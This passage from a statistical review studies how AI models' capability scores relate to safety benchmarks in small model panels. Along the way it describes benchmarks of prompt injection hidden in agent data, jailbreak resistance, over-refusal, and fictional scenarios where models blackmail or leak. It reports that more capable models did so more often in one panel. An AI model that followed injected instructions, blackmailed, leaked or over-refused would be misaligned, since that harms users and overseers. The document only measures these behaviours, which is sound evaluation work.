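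The results were much better when few measures mattered. With 1,000 observations, 1,000 measures and only a handful of very strong effects, the lasso selected all the relevant measures before any irrelevant one. An intermediate case had 250 observations and 18 relevant measures out of 1,000. By the time the lasso had found all 18, an average of 13.4% of its selections were wrong. Without noise, it selected perfectly in 75% of runs. Su and colleagues present these errors as a surprise because 250 observations are just enough by a common approximation. Wainwright's full formula gives 267, which makes the errors less surprising.

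A panel of AI models probably has too few relevant measures for shrinkage noise to build up in this way, but chance correlations are larger in a small panel. With 21 models, 20 independent measures and three relevant ones, the chance correlations violate the irrepresentable condition in about 30% of panels. In those panels, no λ selects the right three measures, even if the safety scores contain no noise. With 40 measures, the condition is violated in nearly half of panels.

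### Synthetic agents with known capabilities

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues simulated AI agents instead of abstract variables in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They infer an agent's capabilities from its results on individual tasks. This is the reverse of predicting safety from capabilities, but it is one way to produce the capability profiles needed for such a prediction.

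They drew 20 synthetic agents, each with known levels of eight capabilities, and simulated whether each agent would pass 19,535 benchmark items. Two language models had rated how much of each capability an item demands. An agent's margin m_k on capability k is its level minus the item's demand, and the margins combine into

z = α − (1/τ) log( (1/K) Σ_k e^(−τ m_k) )

where K is the number of capabilities the item requires and α is a constant. An S-curve turns z into the probability of passing. As τ approaches 0, z becomes the average margin plus α, so a strong capability can make up for a weak one. As τ grows, z depends more and more on the smallest margin, which makes the weakest capability the bottleneck.

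The table gives the average absolute error in the inferred capability levels. The true levels had an average of about 3 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, so guessing 3 for every agent would give an error of about 0.64.

| Capability | τ = 0 (additive) | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 (nearer weakest-link) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
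| Language | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Semantic memory (facts) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Action planning and simulation | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Social cognition | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Object permanence | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
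| Average | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The additive rule did worst on language, semantic memory and information integration, which at least 99% of the items require. A capability that contributes a little to every item is hard to separate from the others. Under a rule closer to weakest-link, some items depend almost entirely on one capability, which makes that capability easier to estimate. For instrumental reasoning, however, the error rose from 0.27 to 0.39 under the rule closer to weakest-link.

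These results don't show that a regression works when the outcome follows a weakest-link rule. Prunty and colleagues always fitted the data with the same τ that had generated them, and they acknowledge that this tests only whether the method is consistent with itself. A researcher who fits a linear regression to a weakest-link safety outcome is using the wrong τ, a case the study did not simulate. Each agent's profile also came from thousands of item results, whereas a safety regression has one row per model.

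Whether all agents shared one α mattered far more than τ. When Prunty and colleagues estimated a separate α for each agent, the agents' true and inferred overall levels correlated at only 0.12, because raising all of an agent's capabilities and lowering its α by the same amount doesn't change any prediction. With one α for all agents, the correlation was 0.98. Both models recovered the relative strengths and weaknesses within a profile equally well.

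### Stability selection

Several methods try to measure how far we can trust a capability after the lasso has selected it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed checking whether the selection survives when the data change:

1. Draw a random half of the models.
2. Lower λ until the lasso has selected q measures.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the measures that the lasso selected in at least a share π of the draws, usually between 60% and 90%.

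The expected number of false selections is then at most q² / ((2π − 1)p). With p = 20 measures, q = 4 and π = 0.9, the limit is 16 / (0.8 × 20) = 1.

This limit assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that every irrelevant measure has the same chance of selection. The second assumption fails for capability benchmarks, since an irrelevant knowledge test that correlates with coding and maths will be selected more often than one that doesn't. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, describe later limits by Shah and Samworth that need neither assumption. Those limits cover only measures with a low chance of selection, so they don't restrict how often the knowledge test is wrongly selected. Hofner and colleagues reply that a measure with such a strong correlation is hard to regard as noise. That is reasonable for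 prediction, but it doesn't tell a developer whether to worry about coding or knowledge.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on real measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of bacteria. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome was due to chance. The lasso with cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. When they also randomised the penalties on individual genes, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled gene. The test was somewhat favourable to the method, because they had picked the six from the 200 genes most strongly associated with the outcome.

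*Stability Selection for Lasso, Ridge and Elastic Net Implemented with AFT Models* (2016) used simulated survival times with as few as 50 observations of 60 measures, 40 of which had no effect. The measures had correlations of up to 0.5. Without stability selection, some relevant measures had a low chance of being selected and some irrelevant ones had a high chance. Stability selection made the choices more consistent.

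All of these simulations had at least 50 observations, so for a panel of about 20 models it is safer to work out what a method's assumptions imply than to extrapolate. With 18 models, each half contains nine, which by Wainwright's formula is enough to identify one relevant measure out of 20 but not two. If three uncorrelated measures again explain half the variance, a rough calculation with q = 4 and a 90% cutoff, ignoring chance correlations, suggests that each relevant measure would pass in only about one panel in six. The method would make few false claims, mainly because it would select few measures. When models are related, it is again safer to sample by developer, keeping each developer's models together.

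### The debiased lasso

The debiased lasso produces a confidence interval for every coefficient, including those that the lasso set to zero. For measure j, the steps are:

1. Fit the lasso to the safety scores, which gives coefficients b̂.
2. Use another lasso to predict measure j from all the other measures, and keep the residuals r_ij.
3. Correct the coefficient: b̃_j = b̂_j + Σ_i r_ij (y_i − x_i·b̂) / Σ_i r_ij x_ij.
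4. Calculate its standard error, σ√(Σ_i r_ij²) / |Σ_i r_ij x_ij|, and take about two standard errors on either side.

The residuals in step 2 are the part of measure j that the other measures don't explain. Step 3 uses that part to put back the effect that shrinkage removed.

The standard theory assumes a linear model with independent noise, and that each measure can be predicted from only a few others. A general factor makes the last assumption doubtful, because every benchmark then helps to predict every other. The theory also requires k log(p)/√n to be small, where k is the number of relevant measures, since otherwise the errors in b̂ leave too much bias. With 20 models, 40 measures and three relevant ones, this quantity is about 2.5. Reducing it to 0.25 would take about 2,000 models.

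The intervals would be too wide even if the correction worked perfectly. Suppose all 40 measures correlate with each other at 0.675, and three of them, with equal coefficients, explain half the variance in safety. Each of the three true coefficients is then 0.27, and its interval extends about 0.54 in both directions.

### Selective inference

An ordinary p-value ignores the fact that the lasso selected a measure because it looked strong. Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with other datasets that would have led to the same selection:

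1. Fix λ in advance, run the lasso, and record the selected measures and their signs.
2. Refit the selected measures with least squares.
3. For each refitted coefficient, find the range of values that would have produced the same selection, with the rest of the data held fixed.
4. Calculate the p-value and interval from a normal distribution cut off at the ends of that range.

The basic version requires a linear model and independent normal noise with known variance. If cross-validation was used to choose λ, the calculation must account for that choice. Each interval is for a coefficient in the regression on the selected measures. If the lasso dropped maths, the coefficient for coding includes any effect of maths that coding captures because the two are correlated.

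With 15 models, uncorrelated measures, a noise variance of 0.5 and λ = 0.3, the lasso selects a measure with a positive sign only if its unpenalised coefficient is above 0.3. A measure with a coefficient of 0.35 has an ordinary p-value of 0.055. But more than half of the irrelevant measures with coefficients above 0.3 also have coefficients above 0.35, so the corrected p-value is 0.55. Its ordinary 95% interval is −0.01 to 0.71, while the corrected one is about −2.1 to 0.64. A coefficient of 0.5 has an ordinary p-value of 0.006 but a corrected one of 0.06, so only a very strong effect would remain convincing in a panel this small.

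### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are fake measures that give the real ones something to compete against. The procedure limits the expected share of selections that are false:

1. For each capability measure, create a knockoff that has the same correlations with the other measures as the original does, without using the safety scores.
2. Run the lasso on the real measures and the knockoffs together.
3. For each pair, calculate W_j, the absolute coefficient of the real measure minus that of its knockoff.
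4. Find the smallest threshold T for which (1 + number of pairs with W_j ≤ −T) / (number of pairs with W_j ≥ T) is no more than the target share.
5. Select the measures with W_j ≥ T.

An irrelevant measure is equally likely to have a higher or lower importance score than its knockoff, so the number of measures whose importance scores are far lower than their knockoffs' estimates the number of false selections.

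The original knockoff method assumes a linear model with normal noise and generally needs at least twice as many models as measures, which rules it out for most panels. A later version allows any number of measures and a nonlinear relationship, but it requires knowing the joint distribution of the capability scores, which nobody can estimate reliably for 40 benchmarks from 20 models. Near-duplicate benchmarks also make it hard to distinguish a benchmark from its knockoff. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.95 and we treat them alike, each one's knockoff must correlate with it at 0.9 or more.

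The count in step 4 causes problems when few capabilities in a panel affect safety. Its numerator is always at least 1, so if the procedure selects any capabilities, it must select at least ten to meet a 10% target and at least five to meet a 20% target. If only three capabilities affect safety, the procedure with a 20% target selects either nothing or at least two wrong capabilities.

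## Observed models: reducing capability to a few dimensions

Researchers can compress all the capability measures into one or a few scores and relate those scores to safety, rather than selecting individual capabilities. This suits capability benchmarks because they overlap so much, and it leaves only a few coefficients to estimate. But the result no longer shows which individual capability matters.

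### One capability score for 26 models

In 2024, Ren and colleagues used the simplest version of this approach. They wanted to know whether popular safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. If so, a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Their main panel had 26 chat models, including the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B, and twelve capability benchmarks on subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They then took four steps:

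1. Standardise each capability benchmark.
2. Find the first principal component of the twelve benchmarks.
3. Use each model's value on that component as its capabilities score.
4. For each safety benchmark, calculate the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the safety scores. This compares only the ranks of the models, so the relationship can be curved as long as it keeps going in one direction.

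The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance, about what the average correlation of 67.5% between capability benchmarks implies. If every pair of the twelve benchmarks had that correlation, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 of the variance, or 70.2%, and each of the other eleven components for less than 3%.

The correlations with safety benchmarks ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A positive value means that more capable models scored as safer.

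| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of demographic groups | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
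| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues call correlations below 40% low and compare high ones with the 67.5% average correlation between capability benchmarks. By that standard, TruthfulQA is hardly distinguishable from a capability benchmark. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track general capability and training compute.

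The 40% cut-off is a convention, and 26 models are too few to apply it precisely. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 70%. That range includes both no relationship and one as close as that between two typical capability benchmarks. The result for ETHICS is much clearer, with an interval from about 62% to 92%. The interval for GCG runs from about −62% to 14%, so even the sign of the correlation is uncertain.

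The sign of the correlation also depends on how researchers score a test. WMDP consists of knowledge questions, and a model gets a higher safety score for answering fewer correctly. Its correlation of −87.5% therefore shows that more capable models know more biology, much as the 82.2% for ETHICS shows that they know more about moral norms, but neither correlation measures how a model would use that knowledge.

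Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy depended on the formula used to measure it. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% with the Brier score and 20.1% with calibration error. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, and the second term dominates across models of very different ability.

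This study had more models than capability measures (n = 26, p = 12), so ordinary regression would have given a unique answer. Using one component is still a strong regularising assumption. It forces the coefficient on benchmark j to equal c × w_j, where w_j is the benchmark's weight in the component, so the safety data determine only c. Capability benchmarks are positively correlated, so the weights normally all have the same sign, and the method then can't represent a case in which coding skill makes models less safe and general knowledge makes them safer.

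### Capability or release date?

The correlations may reflect the history of model development more than capability itself. Capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have had better safety training methods. The negative correlation for WMDP could also become positive in the future if developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models. Someone could even deliberately lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training.

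Release date alone could produce a correlation above the cut-off. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 recent model configurations and found that release date explained about half the variance in the leading capability factor, a correlation of about 0.7. If a safety score also correlated with release date at 0.7, and had no other connection to capability, it would still correlate with the capability factor at about 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7).

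Ren and colleagues use their correlations to guess which safety problems will shrink as models grow, so that researchers can work on the others. They don't claim that the correlations would hold for more capable models or new safety techniques, and they recommend reassessing benchmarks regularly as training methods change.

The results for 27 base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, partly answer the objection. The correlation with capability was 69.7% for TruthfulQA (81.2% in chat models) and −65.6% for sycophancy (−66.8% in chat models). Safety training during the chat stage therefore can't be the main reason for these two correlations. But base models also improve over time, so newer training data could still affect both capability and safety. The study can't show whether making a particular model more capable would change its safety.

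### Three components and an S-curve

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, kept three components instead of one. Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from the computation used in training, but developers differ in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. Ruan and colleagues therefore predict from the capabilities themselves. If y_i is an outcome between 0 and 1 for model i, and s_i1, s_i2 and s_i3 are its component scores, their equation amounts to

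log(y_i / (1 − y_i)) ≈ α + β_1 s_i1 + β_2 s_i2 + β_3 s_i3

The left-hand side is the same logit link that researchers use for refusal rates, so the outcome follows an S-curve. A second equation links each component score to training compute C_i:

s_ik ≈ ν_fk + θ_fk log C_i

Here f is the model family, such as Llama-2. Each family has its own ν and θ, but all families share β. This lets researchers combine models from different developers in one regression, including models whose training compute is secret.

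Ruan and colleagues computed the components from the scores of 77 base models, from 21 families, on a set of standard benchmarks. The first three components accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised maths and coding, and the third emphasised mainly programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9).

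Modeling a new outcome then requires estimating only four numbers, α and three β's, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough to do so. They report that models weaker than GPT-3.5 let them accurately predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, and that programming ability contributed most to the prediction.

These results concern capabilities, and there is less reason to expect three capability scores to predict a refusal rate. An agent's success depends on skills that simpler benchmarks also test, whereas a refusal rate depends heavily on what the developer decided the model should refuse. The line between capability inputs and safety outcomes is also somewhat arbitrary. Ruan and colleagues included TruthfulQA among their capability benchmarks, while Ren and colleagues treated it as a safety benchmark.

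### Are the components just model size?

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the leading component is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns also argues that principal components don't account for measurement error. If one benchmark has an odd answer format that confuses some models, the effect on their scores becomes part of their estimated capability.

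Factor analysis, a method from psychology, gives each benchmark an error term of its own:

x_ij = l_j1 f_i1 + … + l_jm f_im + e_ij

The f's are a model's unobserved capabilities, called factors, and the l's show how strongly benchmark j depends on each one. Kearns's structured capabilities model adds size as a cause of the factors,

f_ik = w_k log N_i + u_ik

where N_i is the model's number of parameters and u_ik is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain. It also uses an S-curve, with a correction for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

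Kearns fitted these statistical models to the results of 4,395 open AI models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. Standard factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. In the structured version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by model size.

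The results don't quite support that conclusion. Kearns also ran a version with the S-curve but without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. So the S-curve split up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The new factors also still track size, one of them (R² of 0.55) more closely than the dominant factor did. Adjusting the scores for size before any factor analysis lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the overlap has some other source.

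To compare predictions, Kearns held out one group of tasks at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a regression to the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the held-out tasks and used it to predict the scores of the top 20%.

| Predictor | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
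| Model size only | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treated the two methods' errors as unrelated samples. A paired test is more suitable because both methods predicted the same tasks, and it gives a p-value of about 0.18. About 70% of the total difference comes from one group of tasks, about the order of events in time. Without that group, the average error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

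The evidence that the structured model predicts better is therefore weak. The poor result for size alone is more informative, because the components would not predict so much better than size if they were just proxies for it. Kearns also notes that none of these tasks measures safety.

### Safety scores have several dimensions too

Compression can also be applied to the outcome side of the regression. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 chat models to 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory is the method behind many standardised exams. It treats each prompt as an exam question and each safe response as a correct answer, and sets

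P(model i passes prompt j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j the prompt's difficulty and a_j its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models just above that difficulty from models just below. Take a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and two models with abilities of 0.5 and −0.5. If the discrimination is 2, they pass 73% and 27% of the time. If it is 0.5, they pass 56% and 44% of the time, so the prompt reveals little about which model is safer. "Ability" here means only the tendency to give the response that a benchmark rewards.

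Even 192 models were too few to estimate parameters for thousands of prompts without regularisation. If a prompt happens to divide the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Rivera and colleagues tested this by splitting the models in half and choosing the 25 most discriminating HarmBench prompts in the first half. In the second half, those prompts kept only 38% of their discrimination. With priors that discourage extreme values, they kept 76%.

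They then estimated one ability per benchmark for each model and ran a factor analysis on the results. This step needed a valid score for every prompt, which only 134 of the 192 models had. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
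| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard gives models higher scores for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score lower on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm.

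The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for the first two. One standard test supported three factors and a variant of it supported two. When Rivera and colleagues fitted all the prompts directly, predictions for held-out models improved a lot with a second dimension, less than half as much with a third, and little with a fourth. BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily, was best with two dimensions. Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the reliable conclusion.

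The scoring method, rather than context, could also explain the contextual harm factor. The factor rests on only two benchmarks, and they are the only two of the eight scored by string matching, which checks answers for particular phrases. Models that refuse in unusual words could score badly on both. Scoring the same answers with a different judge would test this.

When relating capability to safety, the benchmarks' opposing directions matter more than the number of factors. Suppose more capable models refuse more requests of every kind. Their HarmBench scores rise and their OR-Bench-Hard scores fall, so a regression on the average of the two could find no relationship with capability. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging keeps the two changes from canceling out. With that change, Rivera and colleagues could recover the ranking of models on the refusal benchmarks from 25 well-chosen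 prompts with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. But the reversed average measures strictness, and the strictest model is not necessarily the safest. Using separate regressions for harmful compliance and over-refusal avoids having to decide how to weigh one against the other.

A single benchmark can also contain several dimensions. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models' responses to 398 HarmBench prompts. They hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. With one dimension, their predictions gave the actual response a typical probability of 63%. This rose to 77% with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

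However, keeping one dimension and adding a minimum pass rate for each prompt achieved most of that gain, raising the figure to 72%. The hidden responses also came from models whose other responses were in the data, so the result doesn't show how well several dimensions would predict a new model's responses. Still, it suggests that even a HarmBench score combines different behaviours, which may be related to capability in different ways. For example, a model could become better at recognising harmful requests in long contexts without changing how it handles copyrighted text.

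Few safety studies have enough models for this kind of analysis. Wang and colleagues found that the 18 models in their agent-safety audit were too few to support any common factor. Rivera and colleagues used a larger panel, but it is less varied than its size suggests, because seven developers made 122 of its 192 models.

### When tests of dimensionality disagree

Whether to use one dimension or several depends partly on what researchers need the extra dimensions to do. Zhu applied two tests to twelve capability benchmarks to see whether the four economic benchmarks among them measure something that a general capability score misses. Economic benchmarks imitate paid professional work or involve tasks with many steps and software tools.

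The structural test is whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu used a common rule that keeps a factor only if it has more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. On a scale where each benchmark contributes 1, the first factor had a variance of 9.53, far above its threshold, while the second had 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Only the first factor passed, both before and after Zhu adjusted all the scores for release date, so by this test the economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor.

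In the predictive test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A single index, the plain average of those eleven, explained 77.1% of the variance in the held-out scores, while three factors explained 80.8%. The squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the extra factors contained useful information.

The two tests require very different amounts of evidence. The first factor leaves a variance of only 12 − 9.53 = 2.47 for the other eleven dimensions, and the second factor would have needed 64% of that to pass the structural test. The predictive test can detect a much smaller contribution that consistently improves predictions.

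The predictive result held for linear methods such as ridge regression but reversed for methods based on decision trees, although those predicted worse overall. On average, the three factors improved predictions slightly more for the eight other benchmarks than for the economic ones. This suggests that the whole set of benchmarks has more than one dimension, not that economic skills are a distinct capability. The other three economic benchmarks stayed among the predictors, so the test can't show whether academic tests alone would have been enough.

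The first factor in a factor analysis does not always measure general capability. In Zhu's results, the first of the three factors alone explained only 11% of the variance in the held-out scores, while the simple average explained 77.1%. Zhu had rotated the factors to make them easier to interpret, which probably spread general ability across all three. A researcher who needs a measure of general capability may be better off with a simple average.

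The predictive test is more relevant to a study of safety. A second capability dimension is worth keeping if it improves predictions of the safety outcome for models not used in the fit, even if it explains little additional variance in the capability scores. But Zhu had 96 configurations, and an improvement of this size would be very hard to detect with 20.

### What compression leaves out

A safety-relevant capability that varies little across the panel drops out of the leading components, as it does in principal component regression. Ruan and colleagues' three components explain 97% of the variance in capability, but they may capture less of what matters for safety.

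This could hide even a perfect relationship. If the twelve benchmarks in a panel like that of Ren and colleagues all correlated equally with each other, and safety depended entirely on how far a model's coding score exceeded its average on the other eleven, the capability correlation would be 0%.

Some capabilities are hard to include because nearly all models lack them. For example, models' true success rates might be spread evenly between 2% and 6% on a test of hiding one's intentions, and between 10% and 90% on a maths test. The maths rates would have 400 times as much variance, so without standardising, the test of hiding intentions would have almost no influence on the components. Standardising gives the two tests equal variance, but it also enlarges the measurement error. With 100 questions, about three quarters of the variance in the scores for hiding intentions would be noise.

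A skill that only one model has causes a different problem. If only one of 26 models passes a test, its standardised score is 5 and every other model's is −0.2. Any component based on this test mostly separates that model from the rest, and the component's correlation with safety depends on how safe that model is.

Researchers can look for omitted capabilities by checking whether the part of safety that the compressed score doesn't explain correlates with any individual benchmark. With 26 models and twelve benchmarks, though, the largest of these correlations would typically be around 0.4 by chance. Researchers would therefore need to confirm any correlation they find on new models, preferably ones that differ a lot in that skill. If no existing model has a capability, its variance is zero and no method can estimate its effect from the panel, even though it may be the capability that developers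 of next-generation models most need to know about.

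## Observed models: associations that change as the panel grows

Wang and colleagues recalculated some correlations as they added models to their panel in stages. Several changed a lot, including one that had looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Their audit therefore shows how unreliable a correlation from a small panel can be.

They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could swap one agent-safety benchmark for another. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads and test whether the agent follows them. AgentHarm, the fourth benchmark, gives agents harmful tasks. Only five models had AgentDojo scores, so the main comparison of rankings covers the other three benchmarks and the 18 models with valid scores on all three.

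### A trade-off that disappeared

R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels as harmless. Its rank correlation with AgentHarm safety was −0.64 in an early panel of seven models and +0.02 with 18 models. The early correlation was easy to explain, since cautious models might refuse more harmful tasks and also raise more false alarms.

The correlation of −0.64 across seven models has a rough 95% confidence interval of about −0.94 to +0.22, so seven models were too few to establish even its sign. The interval comes from Fisher's method, which converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is −0.76 and its standard error is 0.5, so the 95% interval for z runs from −1.74 to 0.22, which is then converted back to correlations. The result is approximate because the formula assumes independent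 models and normally distributed scores, not ranks.

Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of those sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Chance alone would produce about as many. If two scores are unrelated, their rank correlation across seven independent models will be at least 0.5 in absolute value about 27% of the time, and at least 0.64 about 14% of the time.

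A moderate trade-off is still possible, so the larger panel doesn't show that the true correlation is zero. For 18 models, the same approximation gives an interval from −0.45 to +0.48, and leaving out one developer at a time produced estimates from −0.22 to +0.39.

The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge specificity also fell, from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. This fall is harder to attribute to sampling error, because 0.16 is well below the Fisher interval for the first nine models, which runs from about 0.43 to 0.97. But that interval is valid only if nobody picked the correlation because it was large. Several safety scores, several ways of calculating each one and two capability tests produce dozens of correlations, and the strongest one in a small panel will usually shrink as models are added.

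### How large a correlation has to be

A standard two-sided test has 80% power to detect a correlation whose z value is about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance at the 5% level, plus 0.84 for the power). With 18 models, the standard error is 1/√15, so the z value must be about 0.72. This converts to a correlation of 0.62, the minimum that Wang and colleagues report. The table applies the same approximation to other panel sizes.

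| Models | 95% interval if the measured correlation is 0.5 | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 9 | −0.25 to 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 18 | 0.04 to 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 41 | 0.23 to 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.28 |

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions by language models, used an even smaller panel. It tested whether the intensity of safety training predicted behaviour in five models. The correlation was 0.10, and with so few models it would have needed to be about 0.9 to reach significance.

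Low power also exaggerates the correlations that reach significance. With 18 models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.3, every significant estimate with the right sign is therefore more than 50% too large.

### Removing capability from a safety correlation

Two safety scores may correlate only because both rise with capability. Wang and colleagues adjusted for this with a partial rank correlation. Their measure of capability was simpler than a principal component, just the average of each model's standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. They then took these steps:

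1. Rank the models on safety score A, on outcome B and on capability, giving tied models their average rank.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the A ranks from the capability ranks, and keep each model's residual, the difference between its actual and predicted rank.
3. Do the same for B.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals.

Suppose the line for B has a slope of 0.5 in a panel of 18 models. The average rank is 9.5, so a model with capability rank 15 has a predicted rank of 9.5 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 12.25. If its actual rank is 17, its residual is +4.75, so it is safer than its capability predicts. If models with positive residuals on B also tend to have positive residuals on A, the partial correlation is positive.

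To get a p-value, they shuffled the residuals of B among the models 99,999 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a correlation at least as large as the observed one.

They compared the four benchmarks with three outcomes that none of them had measured. The first was success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The second was avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (misalignment safety), and the third was resisting jailbreaks. Higher scores are better or safer throughout the table, and the number of models ranges from 19 to 21.

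| | Task success | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the last of the nine adjusted correlations is statistically significant. The others could still be substantial. The interval for AgentHarm and task success, for example, runs from −0.79 to +0.23.

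The adjustment also accounts only for what MMLU and GPQA measure, which is mostly knowledge. If planning or tool use affects both A and B, its influence remains in the residuals. Some influence of knowledge remains too, because the two tests measure it with error.

In the top row, more capable models completed more tasks but also blackmailed or leaked more often. In the 20 models with both outcomes, the correlations of capability with each outcome differed by 1.00 (interval 0.49 to 1.48). That difference is better established than the misalignment correlation of −0.44, whose interval (−0.85 to +0.09) includes zero.

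### Capability and misalignment in 40 models

The July 2026 expansion to 41 models covered misalignment and jailbreak safety. One model's truncated answers made its misalignment score unusable, which left 40 models for that outcome. The table shows how capability correlated with misalignment safety in each group, using the same capability scale for every group.

| Group | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
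| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| First additions | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second additions | 13 | +0.01 |
| All additions | 19 | +0.07 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

The 95% interval for the change in correlation between the original and the full panel is −0.25 to +0.78. Because this interval includes zero, the results do not establish that capable models used to be less safe and no longer are. Before the second round, the team predicted that the full panel's correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude the original −0.44. The estimate fell in the predicted range, but its interval, −0.54 to +0.22, included −0.44.

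The full panel includes the original 21 models, so comparing it with the original panel understates the difference between old and new models. Comparing the 21 old models directly with the 19 new ones by Fisher's method gives a p-value of about 0.11. If the true correlations were −0.44 and +0.07, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 57 independent models in each group.

Adding models reduces sampling error, but it gives a better estimate of the relationship only if that relationship is stable. Developers may have changed how they train models against blackmail, in which case the correlation for all 40 models is an average over different periods. A change in the mix of developers doesn't fully explain the result, because subsets of the larger panel with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17. The data can't show whether the remaining change came from newer training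 methods or from chance.

The correlation between capability and jailbreak safety also rose, from +0.08 with 21 models to +0.34 with 41, and the interval for that change includes zero too.

### Developers at similar levels of capability

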